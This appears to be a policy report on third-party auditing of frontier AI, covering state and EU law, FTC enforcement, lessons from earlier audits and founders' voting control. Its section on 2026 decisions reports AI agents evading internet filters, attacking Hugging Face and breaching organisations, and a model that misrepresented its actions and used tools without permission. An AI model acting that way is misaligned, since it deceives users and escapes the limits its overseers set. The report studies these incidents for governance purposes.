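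According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit, at level AAL-2, would cost roughly the same amount. A lawsuit by the state would also bring bad publicity, which may worry the company more than the fine. The audit provisions don't allow the auditor or the state to block a release.

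### California and New York

California and New York both considered outside audits but left them out of their AI safety laws. As introduced, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire auditors and report to the attorney general every year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law has no such requirement. Neither does California's SB 53, although the state's AI policy group had recommended third-party audits. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says that New York's changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

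The remaining requirements are mostly to publish information. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. In California, they must also say how far they involved outside evaluators, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law doesn't apply to companies that only use or host models that others developed.

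SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so the company's own rules become legally binding. But it is hard to find out when a company breaks them. The law firm Akerman says that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying compliance, a gap that Illinois tries to fill by requiring an audit. New York will at least have a specialist office in its Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

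In September 2026, California also passed two laws about auditors, although it still doesn't require large developers to hire one. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law itself says that nobody has to hire one.

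An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to take part. If someone sued over harm from a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive. Fewer companies may now want an audit, but companies that do want one have less reason to look for the most lenient organisation.

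The legislature also loosened the independence rule. An earlier version barred these organisations from any financial, operational or management dependence on the companies they assess. The final version drops "financial" and lets them accept fees at market rates. An organisation that earned nearly all its income from one AI company might therefore qualify, if it convinced the agency that the money didn't affect its judgement.

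The second law, Assembly Bill (AB) 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit of whether a company's AI controls comply with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to report any important evidence or access they lacked, which should make a shallow audit easier to recognise. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

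Auditors may not check work they did for the client, or seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards. Under the final law, an auditor could apply for a job there within days of signing a favourable report.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives a public authority much stronger powers. It covers general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

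The Act doesn't require an outside audit of these models. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that does call for independent outside evaluators. A signatory can go without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do the work. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

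The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million under the Act, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

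No other instrument in the table lets a public authority choose the evaluator and then act on the findings against the company's wishes. However, the Commission's powers are for investigating particular problems and don't require regular audits. A withdrawal would also apply only to the EU market, so a US company could keep using the model in its own offices.

### Federal law in the United States

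No federal law required audits of frontier AI when the six companies signed the Accord. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of the most capable models before release, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes that as voluntary too. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy and fine them at least $1 million for each day they broke the rules. The government would do the testing, which would avoid the problem of companies picking their own auditors.

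The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its four layers into law. Illinois has already planned for a federal law. A developer could satisfy the state's requirements by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule required independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Congress could still override Illinois by passing a law that expressly displaced state rules.

### Enforcing a voluntary promise

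A company can get into legal trouble for breaking a public promise, even if no law required it to make one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC would have a fairly simple case against a company that told customers an independent auditor had confirmed that its safety controls work, when the auditor had only read its policies.

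Much of the Accord would be harder to enforce in this way. "Robust" has no agreed meaning, and a company that tried and failed to arrange a board committee meeting has still aimed to hold one. A company can also announce that it is abandoning a promise, in which case it hasn't deceived customers about what it will do from then on.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order requiring the company to stop and sometimes to undergo regular outside assessments, and it can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. That penalty came seven years after the order, and AI companies may release many generations of models in that time.

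AI Central reports that on 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord was signed, the FTC disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contained their AI agents and what they disclosed about a series of incidents. The agency plans to demand information and compel testimony from executives, and it also wants evidence from METR. An investigation doesn't show that anyone broke the law, but it may affect outside evaluation, because companies could become more careful about what they let evaluators see if a regulator can later demand it.

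Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as a "moat" that keeps competitors out. Someone with that view might be eager to punish false safety claims, or might see little value in making companies keep their promises. If the agency decides not to sue, customers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. But they can write the promises into their contracts, and large customers such as banks and government departments may have enough bargaining power to insist on it.

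A more direct rule in Illinois bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its safety framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general wouldn't have to show that a false statement affected anyone's decision to buy the product.

### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Mondaq's *Leading Tech Firms Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) says these included testing by outside experts and better protection for model weights. As with the Accord, the companies did not commit to a common set of tests. More companies joined later, for a total of 16.

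In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

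The security scores may be too low, because companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their models. A company that scored zero may have done nothing, or it may have done a lot and not disclosed it. An auditor with inside access could tell which. That is an argument for the Accord's third layer, provided that the auditor can publish its conclusion.

High scores don't prove that the promises worked either. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites an earlier assessment by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on public reporting. The FedScoop article adds that the companies might have taken some of these steps anyway. In late 2024, FedScoop asked the 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments under the next president, and only some said yes. The new Accord has one advantage over the 2023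 commitments. From January 2027, anyone can ask a signatory to name its auditor.

### Do audit duties favour the largest companies?

AI Central argues that the Accord benefits the companies that signed it, because they already have safety teams, outside evaluations and some form of board oversight. If Congress made the four layers compulsory, smaller competitors and developers of open models would have to pay to meet rules that the signatories wrote and already meet.

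Much of this objection doesn't apply to the state laws, because they exempt small developers from their most expensive duties. Illinois requires an audit only of companies with revenue above $500 million. An AAL-2 audit would cost roughly $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at that threshold and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Even 0.2% seems too small to drive a company out of the market, although staff time and new record-keeping would add to the cost.

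The Accord has no such threshold and addresses every company that trains and deploys frontier models, so the objection would be much stronger if Congress copied the Accord without adding an exemption. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. Such support from a large company doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI may want to burden its competitors or may prefer one set of rules to fifty.

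Revenue thresholds have a different weakness because revenue doesn't measure danger. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train an extremely capable model while having almost no revenue. The Illinois Act wouldn't require it to be audited unless the revenue of affiliated companies, which the Act also counts, put it over the threshold. New York's original test, based on how much a developer spent on computing, would have been more likely to cover such a start-up, but lawmakers replaced it with the $500 million revenue test. A better rule might require an audit of any company that meets either threshold.

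### Auditing without an agreed standard

The other main objection is that nobody has agreed what a good AI audit looks like. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards exist for judging whether a frontier model is safe. California tells auditors to use widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Kumari observes in *US AI accord* that the White House Accord doesn't choose a testing method either. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves, so they will have a large say in what their auditors look for.

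An auditor can do most of what Illinois's SB 315 requires without a settled science of AI risk, because accountants already have methods for checking whether an organisation follows its own written procedures. If a framework says that a named executive must approve a release after reading certain test results, an auditor can check the records and interview the executive. The auditor would struggle to judge whether those were the right tests, but SB 315 mostly doesn't require that judgement.

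Companies may respond by writing vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. An auditor can check a promise to run five named tests before every release, but can do little with a promise to carry out "appropriate testing". Specific commitments give an auditor more ways to find a violation, so the law could discourage the detail that makes audits useful. Regulators could reduce this effect by setting a minimum level of detail for frameworks, and auditors could say in their reports which commitments were too vague to check.

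Waiting for standards can also slow learning, because auditors learn which methods work partly by doing audits. US law began to require audits of many public companies in the 1930s, more than a decade before the accounting profession approved its first generally accepted auditing standards in the late 1940s. AI auditors will probably have to develop their methods the same way. California's SB 813 could help, since it requires working groups in which engineers from competing AI companies meet with safety experts. The agency's criteria for auditors are due on 1 January 2028, the day the audit duty begins in Illinois, so the first auditors there will have little time to learn from them.

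## Whether audits have changed what companies do

Companies often improve something after an audit, but the timing alone doesn't show that the audit was the reason. The company may have already planned the change, or made it because of a lawsuit, a new law or an accident. A good case that the audit caused the change needs an outside finding that the company learned of before it acted, a change that required the company to give something up, and a comparison with similar companies that had no audit.

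A company that delays a product because of an audit finding shows that it took the finding seriously, whereas rewording a policy costs almost nothing. Measuring an audit's effect also requires a comparison with similar unaudited products, because products often improve without an audit. If an audited product's failure rate falls from 10% to 4% in a year while the rate for similar unaudited products falls from 10% to 7%, only about three of the six percentage points are plausibly due to the audit.

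This test can miss real effects, because a company that expects an audit may fix a fault before the auditor arrives, and the audit then won't record it. The Gujarat pollution experiment comes closest to passing the test, because the researchers chose at random which plants would get stricter audits. The evidence on software and AI companies is weaker.

### Face-analysis software

The best-known case began with *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In 2017, they used photographs of parliamentarians, with a fairly even mix of genders and skin types, to test three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent their paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, in December 2017, and published the results with the companies' names two months later.

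*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best.

| Product | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
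| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, far more than for any other group. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so the audit very likely played some part.

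The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is less convincing, because nobody had tested their products in 2017. Their overall error rates in 2018 were within the range of the three named companies' rates before the audit. That fits the idea that the audit led the three companies to improve, but Amazon and Kairos might have been improving just as quickly from higher error rates.

The repair also served the companies' own interests, because it cut overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points and gave them better products to sell. A company that withholds a product at an auditor's request gets no similar benefit.

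Later tests suggest that the improvement was narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest differences between groups in gender classification, the task outsiders had publicly audited. Both companies had updated their products after those audit results came out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

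Having outsiders run the second test also helped. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the benchmark, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. These decisions cost far more than a software update, but they came more than two years after the audit and during mass protests for racial equality. Campaigners had cited *Gender Shades* when asking companies to stop selling the technology to police, so the audit probably contributed by giving them evidence, though the protests better explain the timing.

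### Hiring tools in New York City

The face-analysis auditors chose their targets and published every result, but New York City's Local Law 144 leaves much more up to the companies. Since July 2023, employers that rely on certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates how often the tool favours each sex and racial group. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and keep using the tool.

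For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or weighs heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might believe that the law doesn't cover it, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

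Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but employers with bad results may not have published them. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense because the city's fines come to at most about $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer more.

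A later and larger collection had similar gaps. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. It also found that missing data on applicants could hide low ratios. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.9. But if another 30 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio is about 0.69.

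Some employers posted each new audit over the previous year's at the same web address, so outsiders who hadn't saved the old one couldn't tell whether the tool had improved. Researchers therefore know little about whether the audits reduced discrimination. The law led some employers to give up the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for New York City jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers were also pulling back. These employers were avoiding the law's requirements rather than responding to an auditor's finding, and applicants gain only if whatever replaces the tools is fairer.

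Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who examines how public agencies perform. The city agency responsible for the law had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right agency.

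The agency agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training and interviews about how the tools work. If it does, this will be a fairly good example of an audit changing a regulator's conduct rather than a company's.

### Large platforms in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an auditor every year, publish the report and say publicly what they will do about its recommendations. The auditor's opinion on each legal obligation is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

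Audit results appear to show that platforms improved. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) finds that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% of the total between the first and second years, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG is one of the main DSA auditors, so it has some interest in showing that the audits work.

Part of the fall may be due to a change in which platforms KPMG counted. The first year covered 19 platforms and search engines, and the second covered 23. If the original 19 had stayed at 11% and the four newcomers had received no negative opinions, the average would have been about 9%, assuming each platform counts equally. The newcomers therefore can't account for the whole fall. However, KPMG's percentages appear to leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion, so an auditor who gives no opinion instead of a negative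 one also lowers the average.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform handled "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected these risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but didn't produce it.

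X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the European Commission was already investigating the same issues and might reach a different conclusion. X then hired another auditor, BDO, which followed an industry group's guidance and withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, X's second report contained no negative opinion on any individual duty, but its overall opinion was negative because of the investigations.

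Platforms can change auditors, and some EU audit rules require them to. X's argument about conflicting conclusions has some merit. But FTI's findings met the first part of the test, and X made no costly change in response, even though the audit opinions on its individual obligations later improved.

Other platforms made some changes. KPMG found that platforms had introduced clearer points of contact and support for more languages, often midway through the audit year. Negative opinions on recommendation systems disappeared. Since the DSA itself required all of this, the audits may have added little pressure beyond the threat of fines. Results got worse for the notices that platforms send to people who report content, telling them what was decided. In the second year, 43% of reports contained a negative opinion on whether these notices arrived promptly and explained how to appeal, and KPMG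 saw little evidence of lasting fixes.

The audits seem to have had even less effect on broader risks. *From First to Second Iteration*, a report by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compared how platforms described threats to public debate and elections in their first and second risk reports, and found no substantive progress. Auditors had often checked only that a process existed. Albert gives the example of the duty to assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when such an assessment was necessary, without saying whether the platform should already have done one.

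Bad overall results were also too common to embarrass any one platform. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 first-year audits as adverse or qualified. IBM had a reason to catch up with Microsoft when a study compared them, but a platform loses little from a bad result that nearly all its competitors share.

The Commission itself has forced some changes. By the end of 2025, it had opened 15 investigations and concluded three. Two ended with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine against X for breaking transparency rules. The X investigation began in 2023, before any platform had published a DSA audit.

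### Factories that passed their audits

An audit can improve everything it covers and still leave people in danger from hazards it doesn't cover. In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had inspected some of the factories for Western clothing brands, but they had mainly checked working conditions and had not assessed whether the building was structurally sound.

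Brands and trade unions responded with a legally binding agreement under which independent engineers inspected buildings and published their findings. The inspections now covered the risk that had killed people, and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, but it took a disaster to bring about both changes.

In 2026, Anthropic's models breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The testers were measuring what the models could do and overlooked the danger from the test environment.

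### What came before the AI companies' decisions

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions that clearly slowed them down. The table lists the most likely trigger for each.

| Decision | Made public | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | 18 August | An incident: its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks | 31 August | An incident: its models breached three organisations |
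| OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models | September | An incident: an agent got around internet restrictions |
| OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Internal tests |

OpenAI announced its August pause eight days before METR and Redwood Research published their reports on the Hugging Face attack. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, until 28 August, two days after the reports came out. OpenAI may have waited for the outside investigators' conclusions or heard them in private. But the attack, which Hugging Face had made public in July, had already given OpenAI a strong reason to stop.

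Anthropic's decision also seems to have followed an incident. The company disclosed the three breaches on 30 July and described its suspensions a month later. It stopped outside evaluators' cybersecurity tests along with some of its own training. Such a pause makes sense when the tests are causing harm, but it temporarily leaves outsiders knowing less about the models.

The September pause began after an OpenAI agent got past filters on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI also introduced monitoring meant to flag unusual behaviour by its agents within 15 minutes. The incident had led OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring, and METR and Redwood testers showed in October that it still had gaps. Auditors may be more useful for checking a company's fixes than for persuading it to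 start making them.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company acting on test results before the public was harmed. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the failed tests included tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier models did, and used outside tools without asking permission. The model fell short of OpenAI's own standard for release. The company planned to train the underlying model further and use it in a later version.

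The cancellation hurt OpenAI commercially, because its annual developer conference was about to begin and Anthropic released a competing model on the same day. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. It was under public pressure too. Asianet Newsable notes that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week.

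OpenAI's internal tests may have been enough on their own, or the summer's incidents may have made its managers take the results more seriously. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could help settle this by checking whether the company set its release standard before seeing the results, and whether earlier models had passed the same tests.

By contrast, OpenAI released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, even though the model had attacked simulated targets unprompted in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters, and OpenAI could reasonably think that the filters made the product safe enough to sell, so the contrast doesn't prove that OpenAI ignores outsiders. But OpenAI cut short SecureBio's testing of Astra, which suggests that outside testing had limited influence on the schedule.

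### Changes after outside review

Evaluators can point to some more direct effects. For example, government institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers then addressed them. It is hard to judge how much these cases matter without knowing how serious the problems were, what the repairs cost, and whether the company's own testers would have found the problems before launch.

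The clearest record of an audit's effect is METR's original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. They are good evidence that an outside reviewer can get a company to correct its public claims. But rewriting a report takes little effort, and describing a model more accurately doesn't make it safer. Even after these reviews, Anthropic published a report in August that METR also criticised.

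Such corrections can still indirectly change what a company does. If a revised report says that a model is closer to a dangerous threshold, the company's own rules may require stronger safeguards sooner. To credit METR with those safeguards, an outsider would need to know that Anthropic wouldn't have introduced them without the revision.

Weaknesses in monitoring systems, like those METR staff found at Anthropic and OpenAI, would be easier to follow up. The same testers could return after a few months and repeat their attacks. If the attacks failed, the company would probably have fixed those faults. The testers could also try new attacks to see whether the company had fixed the underlying problem or only the examples in the report.

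Confidentiality hides audits' successes as well as their failures. An evaluator might persuade a company to delay a launch but be unable to say so because the model is secret. But evaluators and companies both benefit when the public hears that an audit worked, so they may be more likely to disclose successes than cases where a company ignored the advice.

### When audits have moved companies

The face-analysis companies and the worst polluters in Gujarat improved after outsiders measured a specific fault that the companies knew how to fix. The polluters also risked closure, and the face-analysis companies risked looking worse than the competitors named beside them. By contrast, New York employers could often avoid publishing a bad result, and X could replace its auditor.

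When an evaluator finds a fault that a frontier AI company can repair quickly, such as a gap in its filters, the company is in a similar position to the face-analysis companies. The repair costs little and improves the product, so publicity may be enough to prompt it. But when the remedy is to delay a model, the company has a competitive reason to refuse, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. The face-analysis study therefore gives little reason to expect publicity alone to stop a release.

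The events of 2026 show that AI companies will accept costly delays, at least after a public incident or a bad result in their own tests. They don't show whether an outside finding alone would have led to such delays. Four decisions by two companies are too few to support a general rule, and both companies were under unusual public pressure.

Comparing audited AI companies with unaudited ones won't be easy either. There are only a few frontier companies, and those that invite evaluators in are probably more cautious to begin with. Illinois may provide a somewhat better comparison from 2028, because its audit requirement applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Researchers could compare companies just above that threshold with companies just below it, if there are enough of both.

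Auditors could collect better evidence sooner by asking a company to record its planned release date and safeguards before it sees their findings. Any later change would then be visible, and the company could explain it. A company might record a reckless plan to make itself appear to improve, but the auditor could check the plan against the company's internal launch documents.

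## How founders keep voting control, and what follows from it

Dual-class shares give founders at three of the companies that develop frontier AI enough votes to overrule almost anyone who wants to act on an audit finding. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, the parent of Google, as long as they vote together. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which acquired his AI company, xAI, in February 2026.

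### The arithmetic

Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If the founder owns a fraction *f* of all shares, the founder has a majority of the votes when 10*f* > 1 − *f*, or *f* > 1/11, which is about 9.1% of the shares.

Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If a fraction *c* of all shares carries no votes, the founder needs only (1 − *c*)/11 of all shares. Nearly half of Alphabet's shares are non-voting, and if exactly half were, a founder could control the company with about 4.5% of its shares. Alphabet can also use non-voting shares to pay staff or buy other companies without diluting its founders' votes.

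Zuckerberg has about 342 million ten-vote shares, which generally turn into ordinary shares when he sells them. By the formula above, he needs about 231 million to keep a majority, so he could sell nearly a third of his holding and still control Meta.

It is becoming more common for companies to list with more than one class of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic plans to give its founders 50.1% of most shareholder votes through a single share.

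### What the latest filings show

The voting figures below come from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft prospectus for its June 2026 share offering. The figures for economic stakes are less exact. Meta's is calculated from the share counts in its filing. Alphabet's comes from an older shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, and SpaceX's from The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026).

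| | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Zuckerberg | Page and Brin | Musk |
| Economic stake | About 13.5% | About 11% together | About 42% before the offering |
| Votes | 60.8% | 27.4% and 25.3% | 82.3% |
| Power over the board | Elects every director | Elect every director if they agree | Elects every director, a majority of them through a separate class vote |
| Incorporated in | Delaware | Delaware | Texas |
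| Suing directors on the company's behalf | No minimum holding | No minimum holding | Requires 3% of the shares |

Of the three companies, Alphabet has the least secure founder control, because neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone. If they disagreed about a risky model, other shareholders would decide the vote.

Musk's ten-vote shares give him a majority of all votes, and holders of those shares also elect 51% of the directors in a separate ballot. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to both arrangements. The separate ballot lasts as long as a single ten-vote share exists (CII, 2026), so Musk could still choose most of the board if he sold enough shares to lose his overall majority.

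He also votes about 1.3 billion shares that he hasn't earned yet, which carry roughly a fifth of all votes. He earns most of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market value and on building enormous data centres off Earth. None of these conditions concerns the safety of xAI's models.

### Why outside shareholders can't force a change

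In a company without a controlling shareholder, directors who ignore a serious warning may lose the next election. At Meta, directors mainly need to keep Zuckerberg's support. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares for the board's nominees at the May 2026 annual meeting, other shareholders withheld about 55% of their votes from one director, John Elkann. Elkann still won about 83% of the total vote, according to the counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

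Stock exchanges judge a director's independence by employment, family and business ties, so a director can qualify as independent while owing the seat to the founder. Meta classes every director except Zuckerberg as independent, including the heads of companies that buy its advertising or sell it services. Its board considered these ties and concluded that they don't interfere with the directors' judgement. The board may be right in each case, but directors can't easily be independent of a person who can replace them all.

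Controlled companies may also skip some exchange rules. Meta doesn't use the exemptions for its board or its pay and nominating committee. SpaceX does use them, and its three-member pay and nominating committee isn't entirely independent. The committee's chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, counts as independent under the exchange's rules, although he also sits on the board of Tesla, which Musk also runs.

Even controlled companies must have an independent audit committee, but it mainly oversees the accounts, legal compliance and the financial auditor. The White House Accord calls for an independent board committee. Zuckerberg or Musk could fill it with directors who meet the stock exchange's definition of independence, and could replace them if they became inconvenient.

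Shareholders can propose changes to the voting structure, but the founder votes on those proposals too. In 2026, a pension fund proposed that Meta move to one vote per share within about seven years. The proposal failed with 26% of the total vote. Assuming Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, about 85% of the other votes supported it.

Shareholders' remaining option is to go to court. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. In its proposal, the pension fund mentions a $190 million settlement in such a case over Meta's handling of privacy. In 2025, Delaware made suits involving controlling shareholders harder to win, but someone with a few Meta shares can still bring one.

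It is almost impossible for SpaceX shareholders to sue the company's directors. A shareholder must own 3% of the stock, which is worth about $37 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Musk may be the only shareholder who owns enough to sue (Fortune, 2026). Texas law also protects directors unless the shareholder can prove something close to fraud or deliberate wrongdoing.

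SpaceX's bylaws require arbitration for most other shareholder disputes and rule out class actions and jury trials, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) explains. Court cases can make internal documents public even when the shareholders lose. Arbitration is usually private, so outsiders trying to learn how xAI handled a safety warning would lose that source of evidence.

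Investors can still refuse to buy. In May 2026, New York's state and city comptrollers and California's largest public pension fund sent SpaceX a letter that, according to The Texas Lawbook, raised six objections to its governance. The offering went ahead, and SpaceX announced that the underwriters had exercised in full their option to buy extra shares, so plenty of investors were evidently willing to accept Musk's terms.

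### The case for founder control

A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse shareholders who want a dangerous product released. A hired chief executive without that control is more exposed. Suppose one delays a model for six months because of an audit, and the share price falls. An investor can campaign for new directors who promise to release the model, or a rival could buy the company and release it. A founder with majority control can vote down both the new directors and the sale.

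Such a founder can also bear the consequences of the delay. At Meta's value of about $1.5 trillion, a delay that cut the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion. Zuckerberg would lose about $2 billion of that, which he could easily afford, and nobody could dismiss him for it. A hired executive would lose much less money but might be dismissed.

Meta's board defends the dual-class structure on similar grounds, arguing that it lets managers focus on the long term. Another argument applies particularly to AI. If companies agreed to slow down together, a founder with voting control could promise to do so without worrying that shareholders would reverse the decision. That would make the promise more credible, at least for as long as the founder wanted to keep it.

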